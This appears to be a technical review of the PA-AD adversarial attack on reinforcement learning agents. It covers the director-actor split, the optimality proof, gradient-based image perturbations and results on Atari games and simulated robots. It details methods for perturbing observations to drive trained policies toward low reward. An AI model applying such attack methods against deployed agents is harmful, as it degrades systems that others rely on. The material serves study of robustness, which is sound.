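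Two altered images that produce the same action probabilities may differ in how visible they are, or in how easily a defence detects them over several steps. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes a detector that predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then compares the victim's action probabilities for the predicted frame with those for the frame it received. Both images get the same result at that step, but later results may differ because the detector uses the images to predict new frames.

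### Victims with memory

The second assumption fails if the victim remembers what it has seen. *WMAttack* (2026) studies attacks on agents that build an internal model of their world. Such an agent condenses all its past observations and actions into a summary $z_t$ and acts on that:

$$z_t = \phi(o_1, \ldots, o_t,\, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot|z_t)$$

If the victim has memory, an altered image can affect its actions long after the attacker has stopped interfering. Suppose two images both make the victim walk forward with certainty, but one of them also leaves a trace in its memory. At the next junction, the victim turns left and earns 10 if the trace is absent, and turns right and loses 10 if it is present. The two images produce the same immediate action probabilities, but the total rewards differ by 20.

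The equivalence holds only in a weaker form. The environment still responds only to actions, so the attacked victim plays like an agent whose policy depends on the whole history of the game. But the reachable set no longer has an independent part for each state, because each image the attacker uses affects what it can make the victim do later. Even if the attacker treated the victim's memory as part of the state, an image would affect the future through both the action and the memory, and an attacker that chose only action probabilities could not control the memory.

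Sun and colleagues also attacked simulated robots whose networks contain an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. PA-AD lowered these agents' scores, but its theory doesn't cover them.

### Stacked frames

An Atari victim takes a stack of four frames as a single input, which gives it a short memory. This may cause the same problem, depending on where the attacker makes its changes.

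Sun and colleagues apply a new perturbation to the whole stack at every step, just before it enters the network. Each frame appears in four successive stacks, so the attacker can alter the same frame in four different ways. The victim stores only the unaltered frames, so earlier perturbations do not carry over into later stacks. The equivalence therefore holds, and the reachable set has an independent part for each stack.

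This attacker needs access to the victim's internal storage. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, distinguish between changing an agent's internal representation of the environment, which they call its state, and changing only the observations it receives. They consider the second more realistic. An attacker limited to observations alters each frame once, when it arrives, and the altered frame stays in the stack for four steps. At each step the attacker chooses 7,056 new values, while its earlier choices have already fixed the other 21,168. To make the victim move up at one step and down at the next, it has to find a first frame that helps cause the first move without hindering the second.

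Longer stacks extend this dependence. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which trains agents to probe computer networks for weaknesses, tries stacks of up to 32 observations. With the longest stack, an altered observation would influence the agent for 32 steps.

With the same limit on each pixel, an attacker who can rewrite the whole stack of frames can do anything a frame-by-frame attacker can. The strongest whole-stack attack is therefore at least as damaging, and PA-AD's Atari results may overstate the damage an attacker could do by altering each frame only once.

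## The director and the proof that its smaller problem suffices

Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack puts the victim on the outermost boundary of the reachable set of policies, where no permitted image can push it further from its own policy in the same direction. An attacker looking for the strongest attack can therefore pick a direction in each state and push as far as the budget allows, without searching every reachable policy. In PA-AD, the director picks the direction and the actor pushes the victim that way. The director's task is its own Markov decision process, which Sun and colleagues call the Policy Adversary MDP (PAMDP).

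### The director's decision problem

The PAMDP keeps the game's states and discount factor but has its own actions, transitions and rewards. An action is a request $\hat{a}$ to the actor, and $g(\hat{a}, s)$ is the altered image that the actor returns for that request in state $s$.

Against a deterministic victim such as a DQN, the director names one of the victim's own actions, so in Pong it has six options. If $\pi_D(\tilde{s})$ is the action the victim takes when it receives $\tilde{s}$, the transitions and rewards are

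$$\hat{P}_D(s'|s,\hat{a}) = P\big(s'|s,\, \pi_D(g_D(\hat{a},s))\big), \qquad \hat{R}_D(s,\hat{a}) = -R\big(s,\, \pi_D(g_D(\hat{a},s))\big)$$

Both depend on what the victim does, which may differ from what the director requested. The actor looks for the image that gives the requested action the largest lead over its closest rival:

$$g_D(\hat{a},s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat{a}|\tilde{s}) - \max_{a \ne \hat{a}} \pi(a|\tilde{s})\Big]$$

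For a DQN, $\pi$ is the softmax of the Q-values. If the lead is positive, the victim takes the requested action. If no permitted image gives a positive lead, the actor returns the one with the smallest deficit, and the victim takes the action with the highest Q-value for that image.

Against a victim that samples its actions, the director names a direction in which to shift the probabilities. A direction has one component per action, and the components sum to zero because any probability added to one action must come from others:

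$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \Big\{ d \in [-1,1]^{|A|} : \sum_i d_i = 0 \Big\}$$

With 18 actions, this leaves 17 free dimensions. The length of $d$ has no effect on an exact actor, so the real choice has only 16. The transitions and rewards are averages over the actions that the victim might sample:

$$\hat{P}(s'|s,\hat{a}) = \sum_a \pi(a|g(\hat{a},s))\, P(s'|s,a), \qquad \hat{R}(s,\hat{a}) = -\sum_a \pi(a|g(\hat{a},s))\, R(s,a)$$

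The actor finds the image that shifts the probabilities furthest in exactly the requested direction:

$$g(\hat{a},s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \|\pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s))^\top \hat{a} = \|\pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s)\|\,\|\hat{a}\|$$

The dot product of two nonzero vectors equals the product of their lengths only when the angle between them is zero, so the constraint requires the shift to point in the same direction as the request. The unaltered image always satisfies the constraint because it produces no shift. So if no permitted image moves the probabilities in the requested direction, the actor leaves the victim's behaviour unchanged.

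The fork example is small enough to solve completely. Each of its two states has two actions, so there are only two directions per state, and the director has four policies to compare:

| Request at the fork | Request in the room | Victim's expected reward | Director's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to go right | Less likely to take the good exit | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Less likely to go right | Less likely to take the good exit | −0.2 | 0.2 |
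| Less likely to go right | More likely to take the good exit | 1 | −1 |
| More likely to go right | More likely to take the good exit | 9 | −9 |

The best request at the fork depends on what the director will request in the room.

Later papers that refer to PA-AD do not always describe this problem. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an adversary that outputs a worst-case action in each state, which matches the deterministic version. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that use visual world models, expands the name to "Policy-Aware Adversarial Attack" and describes a learned policy that outputs the whole perturbation. This is the pixel-space attacker's problem and has no director or actor, so a weak score for that baseline would be little evidence of how well PA-AD performs.

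### One step of the attack

Sun and colleagues' Algorithm 1 repeats the following steps:

1. The director receives the true state $s_t$, here a stack of four frames, and samples a request $\hat{a}_t$ from its current policy.
2. The actor computes an altered stack $\tilde{s}_t$ within the budget, using the victim's gradients.
3. The victim receives $\tilde{s}_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$.
4. The game moves on from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and pays the victim a reward $r_t$.
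5. The director stores $(s_t, \hat{a}_t, -r_t, s_{t+1})$ and updates its policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The stored record contains the request but not the altered image or the victim's action. It is a fair sample of the PAMDP because the rewards that follow a request average to $\hat{R}$ and the next states occur with the probabilities given by $\hat{P}$. The director can therefore learn without knowing the rules of the game or calculating which policies are reachable.

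After training, the director no longer needs to explore. It can make the same request every time it sees the same state, because the PAMDP also has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

The actor still has to compute a gradient for every image. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) compares this with attacks that train a network to output perturbations. Such a network needs the victim's gradients only during training, whereas PA-AD remains a white-box attack for as long as it is in use.

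### Training the director

Like the pixel-space attacker, the director has the same network design as the A2C victims and trains with ACKTR on Atari. Sun and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.0001 against DQN victims and 0.0007 against A2C victims.

The director reads the same 28,224 numbers as the pixel-space attacker. It has to learn to find the ball and the paddles and judge which positions are bad for the victim. Sun and colleagues say that learning an optimal adversary is as difficult as learning an optimal policy in a reinforcement learning problem.

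Only the attacker's output gets smaller. For 18 actions, ACKTR's matrix for the output layer has 324 entries instead of nearly 800 million. In the linear example, an attacker with 17 free numbers would need about 18 trials on one image instead of 28,000, ignoring variation from the rest of the game. If the victim had more actions than inputs, there would be no saving.

The director's random choices also have larger effects than random pixels do. Even an untrained director triggers a gradient attack at the full budget, so different requests can lead to noticeably different play. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 111 input values, Sun and colleagues found that PA-AD cut the victim's score significantly from the start of training, while SA-RL was initially about as effective as random noise. PA-AD also trained faster, although it computes an extra gradient at every step. Five million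 steps on Ant took 3.76 hours on average, compared with 4.88 for SA-RL.

### Why the actor belongs inside the environment

The director could instead plan as if every change it requests in the victim's action probabilities were achievable, but it can then choose a weaker attack. Take the victim whose probabilities for three actions are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and suppose that its expected future reward is 4 after action 1, 1 after action 2 and −10 after action 3. Without an attack, its expected reward is 0.3. Moving 0.3 of probability from action 1 to action 3 would reduce this to −3.9, so the director would request that direction. But if no permitted image raises the third probability above 0.25, the request can lower the expected reward only to −0.4, at (0.45, 0.3, 0.25). The director would pass over a shift from action 1 to action 2, although the actor can reach (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which lowers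 the expected reward further, to −0.6.

A director that trains with the actor in place can learn this from rewards. The director never observes how far the probabilities moved, but it receives less reward for requests that the actor can carry out only slightly than for those the actor can carry out well.

The director's training rewards what follows a request, whether or not the victim takes the requested action, so the director can also learn from failed requests. Suppose it requests "down" from a Pong DQN, but no permitted image produces that move, and the image that comes closest makes the victim move up. The director's record links the request for "down" to what happened after the victim moved up. If this lowers the victim's reward, the director learns to repeat the request.

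The victim's policy is fixed and the actor follows a fixed procedure, so the director can treat both as part of its environment. The same request in the same state then always has the same probabilities of leading to each outcome. If the actor were also learning, the effect of a request would change during training, and past experience would become unreliable. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "meta-MDP" for an attacker's problem in which the environment includes the victim's interaction with the game under attack, not just the game. In the PAMDP, the environment also includes the actor, which is part of the attacker.

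### Optimal formulation

To state what the PAMDP achieves, Sun and colleagues define a property of attack algorithms. An algorithm has an optimal formulation if, for every Markov decision process, victim policy and budget, every optimal solution to the algorithm's objective is a strongest attack:

$$H^{\text{Algo}}_\epsilon \subseteq H^*_\epsilon = \Big\{h^* : h^* \in \arg\min_{h \in H_\epsilon} V^{\pi_h}(s) \text{ for every } s \Big\}$$

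Here $H_\epsilon$ contains all attacks within the budget, and $H^{\text{Algo}}_\epsilon$ contains those that solve the algorithm's objective perfectly. MinBest fails the definition because its solution at the fork is not the strongest attack. MaxDiff also fails because one of its solutions there is not the strongest attack, although another is.

The definition of an optimal formulation concerns an attack's objective, not the method for solving it. Trying every combination of images in every state would also qualify, as would SA-RL, even though it barely affected most Atari scores. The gradient attack by Zhang and colleagues has no optimal formulation, although it brought a Pong DQN down to −21, the lowest possible score.

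### The proof

By Theorem 7, an optimal director produces a strongest attack for any fixed victim and any budget. Sun and colleagues prove this by contradiction, using an intermediate decision problem in which the attacker chooses the victim's action probabilities directly. Any choice outside the reachable set earns a reward of $-\infty$, so the best policy in this problem is a strongest attack by construction. The intermediate problem can't be used in practice because the attacker would have to know the reachable set in advance. The PAMDP allows any request, and they have to prove that its optimum is just as good.

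The argument is shorter with the Bellman equation for the strongest attack. Let

$$q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

be what the victim can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the strongest attack follows from then on. The strongest attack then chooses, from the reachable probabilities $\mathcal{R}_\epsilon(s)$, those with the lowest average $q$:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{R}_\epsilon(s)} \sum_a p(a)\, q(s,a)$$

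The actor always stays within the budget against either type of victim, so every request produces behaviour that some permitted image could produce. Therefore, no director can push the victim's value below $V^*$. The proof must still show that a director can reach $V^*$.

For a deterministic victim, let $a$ be the action that the strongest attack makes it take in state $s$. Some permitted image must give $a$ a positive lead over every other action. If the director requests $a$, an exact actor returns the image with the largest lead, which is at least as large and so also positive. The victim therefore takes $a$. A director that does this in every state produces the same policy as the strongest attack and leaves the victim with $V^*$. (This assumes that ties between actions don't matter.)

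For a victim that samples its actions, let $p^*(\cdot|s)$ be its probabilities under a strongest attack on the outermost boundary. The director requests

$$\hat{a} = p^*(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s)$$

which is a valid direction because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The actor moves from $\pi(\cdot|s)$ along this line to the furthest point that any permitted image can produce. Because $p^*(\cdot|s)$ is on the outermost boundary, it is that point, and the victim ends up with exactly the probabilities $p^*(\cdot|s)$. Repeating this in every state again gives $V^*$.

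Every optimal director therefore leaves the victim with exactly $V^*$ in every state, so it produces a strongest attack, as the definition requires.

The proof for the stochastic case has a small gap if the strongest attack should leave the victim alone in some state. The director's request is then zero, so every image satisfies the actor's constraint and the actor returns the largest shift in any direction. As Sun and colleagues define it, the outermost boundary also excludes the victim's own probabilities. The theorem still holds because the average of $q$ changes linearly along any direction. If leaving the victim alone is strictly better for the attacker than every alternative within reach, all directions that would lower the average must be out of reach. If the director requests one of them, the actor correctly does nothing.

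### Which premises hold on Atari

The proof assumes a finite Markov decision process, a fixed victim without memory, and an actor that solves its problem exactly. Against a stochastic victim, the actor must also match the requested direction exactly. Under these assumptions, the conclusion holds for a director that has fully solved the PAMDP.

An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, so its games have a finite number of states. But the director receives only the last four frames, not the contents of that memory. Two different states can look the same on screen, such as when an enemy is out of view or a timer is hidden. An attacker that also used earlier frames might do better than any director limited to the last four. This probably matters little in Pong, where four frames show nearly everything, and more in games with hidden information.

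The victims fit the theorem better. Both the DQN and the A2C agents have fixed policies and respond only to the current stack, which the attacker can rewrite in full at every step.

Against ordinary Atari agents, the actor takes a single FGSM step, which would find the best image only if the network were linear. For a deterministic victim, the actor's objective is the one in the definition, which Sun and colleagues call "the original unrelaxed objective". They write that the actor solves it, but one gradient step only approximates its maximum. The actor may therefore miss an action that some permitted image would produce, and if the strongest attack needs that action, training the director will not recover it.

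Against A2C victims, the actor also uses a relaxed objective that rewards alignment with the request without requiring it. This may make the director's learning easier. If the reachable probabilities form a very thin strip, an actor that must follow the requested direction exactly can move only a tiny distance in most directions, so most of the director's exploratory requests would have almost no effect. A relaxed actor can turn a slightly wrong request into a useful shift along the strip. However, some points on the boundary may no longer correspond to any request.

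With an inexact actor, the PAMDP is still a well-defined decision problem, but its optimum is the best attack that this actor can carry out. The loss compared with the strongest attack is limited if the actor is nearly exact. Suppose that in every state some request gives an average $q$ within $\delta$ of the minimum. Let $V^g$ be the victim's value under the best director for this actor. Errors at later steps count for less because of discounting, so their total is at most

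$$V^g(s) - V^*(s) \le \delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \cdots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 at each step could lower the attacker's discounted reward by up to 1 unit. Sun and colleagues do not measure $\delta$ on Atari, so the bound doesn't show how close their attack comes to the strongest one.

The theorem also concerns discounted reward, while the experiments report the total game score. An attack that delays the victim's points can lower the discounted reward without changing the final score. Sun and colleagues' Atari setup also clips rewards to between −1 and 1 during training. If the director trains on clipped rewards, it receives no more reward for depriving the victim of 1,000 points at once than for depriving it of 100.

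### Whether the director finds the optimum

ACKTR isn't guaranteed to fully solve the PAMDP in 5 or 10 million frames. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning usually doesn't reach the global optimum in large problems. They argue that the resulting errors could be much more severe than those from the actor's relaxed objective, so a smaller decision problem is worth some loss of exactness. PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL on Atari supports this argument, although it can't show how much room for improvement remains.

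In a few cases, the score shows that the director came close to the strongest attack. On MountainCar, where the lowest possible score is −200, PA-AD reduced a DQN victim to −199.45, while SA-RL reached −128 in the same number of steps. PA-AD also reduced the Pong DQN to −21, the lowest possible score in that game. If a score stays above the game's minimum, it is unclear whether the victim withstood the strongest attack or the director failed to find it.

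Training settings can greatly affect how much damage a PA-AD attacker does. Sun and colleagues searched over 216 settings on the walking robot. About 10% of the attackers lowered the victim's score to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% lowered it to between 1,000 and 2,000. The rest did less damage, although all were solving the same problem. For the main robot experiments, the researchers trained 50 PA-AD attackers and reported the strongest. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also searches over settings when it uses PA-AD to test agents, and the values it lists allow 432 combinations. A wider search might also have produced stronger PA-AD attacks on Atari.

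The clearest evidence that PA-AD can fail to find the strongest attack comes from simulated robots. Their actions are continuous, so the director chooses a motor command, and the actor finds the image that brings the victim's command closest to it. The deterministic proof mostly carries over, because an exact actor can match any reachable command, so PA-AD and SA-RL should have the same optimum. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, SA-RL reduced the victim's average score from 7,117 to −660, while PA-AD reduced it only to −356. The gap is more than five times its standard error over 50 games.

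Nakanishi and colleagues found larger gaps on Ant. They trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, against a standard agent that scored 6,583 without an attack. SA-RL lowered the agent's average score to −1,953 with SAC and −725 with PPO, while PA-AD lowered it to −1,047 and −7. Against one of their robustly trained agents, the two PA-AD attackers left average scores of 4,944 and 4,585, while a gradient attack that minimised the Q-value at each step lowered the score to 1,487. Each average comes from only 20 games, and the scores vary widely, but the difference between PA-AD and the gradient attack is too large to be due to chance.

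## How the actor turns a requested shift into an image

The actor searches for an image within the budget that produces the shift the director requested. Against a DQN, this is a targeted attack, which tries to make a network give one particular wrong answer. Against an A2C agent, the target is a direction of change in the action probabilities, which is harder to express as a quantity that a gradient method can increase.

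### Forcing an action on a DQN

Let $J_D(\tilde{s}; \hat{a})$ be the requested action's lead over its closest rival in softmax probability, which an exact actor would maximise. The single FGSM step that Sun and colleagues use against ordinary Atari agents is

$$\tilde{s} = s + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} J_D(s + \delta; \hat{a})\big)$$

(Their pseudocode has the sign of $\delta$ itself in the last step, which must be a slip for the sign of the gradient.)

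A linear victim shows which requests can succeed. Suppose each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 28,224 inputs, and the weights of any two actions differ by 0.01 on average, ignoring sign. With a budget of 0.0005, the actor raises every input that favours the requested action over its rival and lowers the rest. Each input closes the gap by 0.000005 on average, so together they close it by

$$28{,}224 \times 0.01 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.14$$

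Suppose the victim has three actions with Q-values of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.80. Without an attack, it takes the first. The second trails by 0.05, a gap well within what the actor can overcome, so the actor can make the victim take it. The third trails by 0.20. The largest possible shift would still leave it 0.06 behind, so no permitted image makes the victim take it.

A request for the third action may change the victim's action even if the victim doesn't take the third. If the actor's step lowers the first Q-value by 0.10, raises the third by 0.04 and leaves the second alone, the values become 0.90, 0.95 and 0.84, and the victim switches from the first action to the second.

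The second action becomes reachable at a budget of about 0.00018, just under the 0.0002 that Sun and colleagues used against the Pong DQN. The third needs at least 0.00071. It may need more, because a single image has to make it rank above both other actions.

### Margin or cross-entropy

Sun and colleagues also allow a simpler objective, cross-entropy, which raises the log-probability of the requested action without singling out its closest rival. In terms of the Q-values, its gradient is

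$$\nabla \log \pi(\hat{a}|\tilde{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|\tilde{s})\,\big(\nabla Q(\tilde{s},\hat{a}) - \nabla Q(\tilde{s},a)\big)$$

The actor therefore pushes down the Q-value of every other action in proportion to that action's softmax probability. A DQN's Q-values are often close together, which makes these probabilities nearly equal. For Q-values of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.80, they are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If the target is the second action, the actor pushes the third down almost as hard as the first, even though the agent would not have chosen the third.

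The waste is modest in the linear example. If each action's weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, a cross-entropy step narrows the gap between the first two actions by about 0.126, or 89% of the maximum. With 18 actions of nearly equal value, the step achieves about 73% of the maximum.

Cross-entropy can also succeed where a step on the margin fails. Suppose the Q-values are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.95, and the director requests the third action. Raising one group of pixels by the full budget closes the gap to the first action by 0.08 but widens the gap to the second by 0.02. Raising another group closes the gap to the second action by 0.08 but widens the gap to the first by 0.02. Lowering either group has the opposite effect. A margin step depends only on the gap to the first action, which has the highest Q-value, so it raises the first group and lowers the second. This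 puts the third action 0.05 ahead of the first but 0.14 behind the second, and the victim takes the second. A cross-entropy step depends on both gaps and raises both groups, which puts the third action ahead of the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.02.

Smaller steps on the margin wouldn't help in this example. After one step against the first action, the second becomes the closest rival, and the step against it undoes the previous one.

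### One step or thirty

FGSM is PGD with a single step of the full budget, as noted in the slides for *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*. That step is the best possible when the gap between two actions is exactly linear, but a real network may need more steps.

Sun and colleagues used 30 steps against robustly trained agents because they found it hard to change such an agent's decision with a small perturbation. Each step is $\epsilon/10$, so the steps add up to three times the budget, and an input that first moves in the wrong direction can still cross from one limit to the other. The actor used cross-entropy in this test even though the agents acted deterministically, which qualifies Sun and colleagues' statement that the actor needs no relaxed objective for deterministic victims.

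Thirty steps take thirty gradient computations per image instead of one, or 150 million over 5 million training steps. This helps explain why the standard Atari attack uses FGSM.

### When the actor falls short

A weak actor reduces the number of actions the director can make the victim take. If the one-step method achieved only 30% of the linear prediction in the first example, it would narrow the gap by 0.042. That is slightly too little to produce the second action, so the victim would take its preferred action whatever the director requested.

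Failures matter more when an attack depends on several moves in a row. If the actor succeeds 90% of the time, independently at each step, it can force a particular sequence of five actions 59% of the time. If it succeeds half the time at each step, it can force the sequence only 3% of the time. A director trained with its actor can search for routes that need fewer difficult requests, but those routes may not include the strongest attack.

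### Why the Pong agent was easier to attack than an image classifier

A 100-step targeted attack guided by the actor's cross-entropy objective succeeded every time on a Pong DQN at a budget of 0.005. Sun and colleagues ran the same attack on an image classifier of similar design, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. It produced the randomly chosen label only 15% of the time.

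The first of their two explanations concerns training. A classifier trained with cross-entropy can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the correct label's score and the others. A DQN learns to make its value estimates consistent with the Bellman equation, which doesn't push the values of the best and second-best actions apart. If both networks are about equally sensitive to changes in their input, the DQN's smaller gaps are easier to close.

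The second explanation is that agents commonly use small networks. The standard DQN has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, while image classifiers can have a hundred layers. Earlier research had linked greater capacity to greater robustness. This explanation may hold for agents and classifiers in general, but it can't explain the difference between 100% and 15%, because the two networks in the test had similar designs.

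The training explanation is plausible, but the test also changed several other things. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, about a ninth as many as a stack of Atari frames. If the average slopes were the same, the same budget would move a gap about nine times as far on the DQN. Unless Sun and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, the difference in the number of inputs could explain much of the result.

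Pong itself also makes the gaps between Q-values small. Its six actions amount to only three different moves, because the fire button does nothing during a rally. Some of the randomly chosen targets therefore duplicated the victim's own choice, and forcing them would do no harm. Even for different moves, the true Q-values are often close, since a paddle that moves one step late can usually still reach the ball.

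A fairer test would train two networks of the same design on the same Pong frames, one by Q-learning and the other with cross-entropy to predict the DQN's actions. If the second were much harder to attack, the difference would have to come from the training objective. The existing experiment shows only that a small budget was more than enough against one Pong agent, not that reinforcement learning makes networks fragile in general. This result matters for PA-AD because the director can rely on nearly every request succeeding at that budget.

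### Shifting an A2C agent's probabilities

For an agent that samples its actions, let $\Delta = \pi(\cdot|\tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)$ be the shift in its probabilities and $d$ the requested direction, scaled to length 1. The actor's exact problem is to maximise $\|\Delta\|$ subject to $\Delta^\top d = \|\Delta\|$, so that the whole shift lies in the requested direction. The images that satisfy this condition form an awkward, non-convex set, and a gradient step from one of them will usually leave it. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a reward for alignment:

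$$J(\tilde{s}; d) = \|\Delta\| + \lambda\, \frac{\Delta^\top d}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the shift and the request. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much direction counts relative to distance. Sun and colleagues set it to 1.

The actor may choose an image whose shift is partly off course. Suppose one image produces a perfectly aligned shift of length 0.1, and another a shift of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.7, about 46 degrees off. With $\lambda = 1$, they score 1.1 and 1.2, so the actor chooses the second. With $\lambda = 5$, they score 5.1 and 4.0, so it chooses the first. The longer shift moves the victim's action probabilities further in the requested direction, 0.35 against 0.1, but it also moves them 0.36 perpendicular to that direction, which might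 help or hurt the victim.

At small budgets, the objective $J$ can instead favour direction too much over length. If the possible shifts are all short, the cosine dominates the score. A perfectly aligned shift of length 0.001 scores 1.001, while a shift of length 0.05 with a cosine of 0.94 scores 0.99. An actor that maximised $J$ exactly would choose the shorter shift and barely affect the victim. A one-step actor avoids this because it always moves the pixels by the full budget, so replacing it with a better solver could weaken the attack.

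### A simpler objective

Sun and colleagues call $J$ a Lagrangian relaxation. The standard form of that technique would multiply $\lambda$ by the amount by which an image breaks the condition:

$$\|\Delta\| + \lambda\,\big(\Delta^\top d - \|\Delta\|\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the two lengths cancel and leave $\Delta^\top d$, the distance the victim's probabilities move in the requested direction. This objective would allow sideways movement but would still permit the strongest attack. If $q(s,a)$ is the victim's expected reward after action $a$ when the strongest attack follows, a shift $\Delta$ changes the expected reward by $\sum_a \Delta_a\, q(s,a)$. The director could request the direction $-q$, adjusted so that its components sum to zero, and an exact actor would return the image that lowers the expected reward most.

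The published objective has no such guarantee, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may lose optimality. In practice, though, a single step may make the two objectives equivalent. At the original image, $\Delta$ is zero, so the cosine is zero divided by zero and has no gradient. The pseudocode doesn't give a different starting point. Software libraries commonly solve this by setting a minimum for the denominator, and they treat the gradient of the length at zero as zero. An actor built this way would compute

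$$\nabla_\delta J = c\,\lambda\, \nabla_\delta\big(\Delta^\top d\big)$$

for some positive constant $c$. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so the step would be the same as for the simpler objective, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

### When no change would be best

The relaxed objective rewards shifting the victim's action probabilities even in states where the attacker should leave the victim alone. For example, the victim may already favour its worst action so strongly that any change to the image makes that action less likely. Under the exact problem, the director can request a direction in which no permitted image moves the probabilities, and the actor then leaves the image unchanged. A relaxed actor will usually shift the probabilities in some other direction.

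Such states should be uncommon against an A2C agent when the budget is small. Close to the original image, reversing a perturbation roughly reverses the shift in probabilities. If one shift would help the victim, the director can request the opposite shift, which would normally hurt it. The exception is a state in which the original image already gives nearly the lowest expected reward of any image around it. Expected reward changes little close to that image, so an unwanted shift does little harm to the attack.

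Against a DQN, the attacker often does best by leaving the victim's action unchanged, but the director can simply request that action.

### Tests of the relaxed objective

To defend the relaxation, Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD still finds the strongest attack in three small environments. However, none of these environments tests how well the actor balances distance against direction.

In the three-action example, each attack picks a point from a disc. A disc extends equally far in every direction, so the point that best matches the requested direction is also as far away as possible, and the actor doesn't have to trade direction against distance. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, PA-AD did as much damage to an A2C agent as SA-RL did, and learned faster. But CartPole has only two actions, so the probabilities can only move back or forth along a line, and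 a shift can't be partly in the wrong direction. In MountainCar, the victim was a DQN agent, for which the actor doesn't need the relaxed objective.

A more useful test would attack an A2C agent with several actions and compare the relaxed actor with a slower search that keeps to the requested direction. It would have to measure the damage as well as the angle between the requested and actual shifts, because a shift that departs from the requested direction can do more damage.

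Sun and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 and found little effect. The average Pong score ranged from −20 to −18 and the Boxing score from 14 to 21, with no clear trend. Of the two simulated robots, Ant scored between −2,597 and −2,239, and Walker between 795 and 954.

It isn't clear that $\lambda$ played any part in these attacks. It is part of the version for agents that sample their actions, but the unattacked scores of 21 on Pong and 96 on Boxing match those of the DQN victims in the main experiment. That experiment's A2C agent scored 20 on Pong, and it had no A2C agent for Boxing. The unattacked robot scores also match those of agents that acted deterministically, and the standard actor doesn't use $\lambda$ against such agents. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot results are identical to those in the main experiment.

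The paper doesn't specify the objective or budget used in this test. Sun and colleagues may have applied the relaxed objective to the softmax of the DQN's Q-values. With $\lambda = 1$, the Pong agent scored −19 under PA-AD in this test and −21 in the main one, so the two attacks differed in some way. If the actor used the deterministic objective throughout, the small differences between rows reflect only the randomness of training and play. Even with the relaxed objective, a single step from the original image could make $\lambda$ irrelevant for the reason above. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack on A2C agents tolerates a poor choice of $\lambda$.

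The code could show which objective the test used, and anyone could repeat the test on A2C agents. The weights that Furong Huang's Lab at UMD released as *PA-AD* include separate folders of A2C victims and attackers.

### Continuous actions

Against simulated robots, the actor minimises the distance between the victim's motor command and the director's target $\hat{a}$:

$$g(\hat{a}, s) = \arg\min_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \|\pi_D(\tilde{s}) - \hat{a}\|$$

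If the victim samples its commands from a normal distribution, the actor can try to move the mean to the target. Sun and colleagues also describe a version that matches the whole distribution to a narrow one centred on the target, which both moves the victim's commands toward the target and makes them less random.

If the target is within reach, this actor's ideal image hits it exactly, even when the budget allows a larger shift. The director therefore has to learn how far and in which direction to move the command. Sun and colleagues attribute PA-AD's strong start on Ant to the actor always moving the policy as far as possible. That describes the A2C version, but the Ant victim acted deterministically and faced the target-matching actor. An untrained director could still cause large shifts on Ant if most of its random targets were out of reach.

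## What the attack did to standard Atari agents

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on thirteen trained Atari agents, with a DQN for each of seven games and an A2C agent for each of six. The agents were fairly basic even for 2021 and 2022, when the tests were done. They lacked refinements such as Rainbow, an improved version of the DQN, because the work was mostly a proof of concept. For each agent, the researchers chose one budget between 0.0002 and 0.005 and averaged every score over 1,000 games.

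The table compares PA-AD with the heuristic attack that left the agent with the lowest score, out of MinBest, its momentum variant, MaxDiff and, for DQNs only, MinQ. The DQN figures changed between an earlier version of the paper and the final one. The three rows marked "2021" use the earlier figures, and the other DQN rows use the final ones.

| Victim | Game | Budget | No attack | Best heuristic | PA-AD |
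|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 19 |
| DQN | Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | −21 |
| DQN | RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 0 |
| DQN | Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
| DQN (2021) | Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| DQN (2021) | Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 649 | 523 |
| DQN (2021) | Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 7 | 1 |
| A2C | Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 74 | 44 |
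| A2C | Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 46 | 4 |
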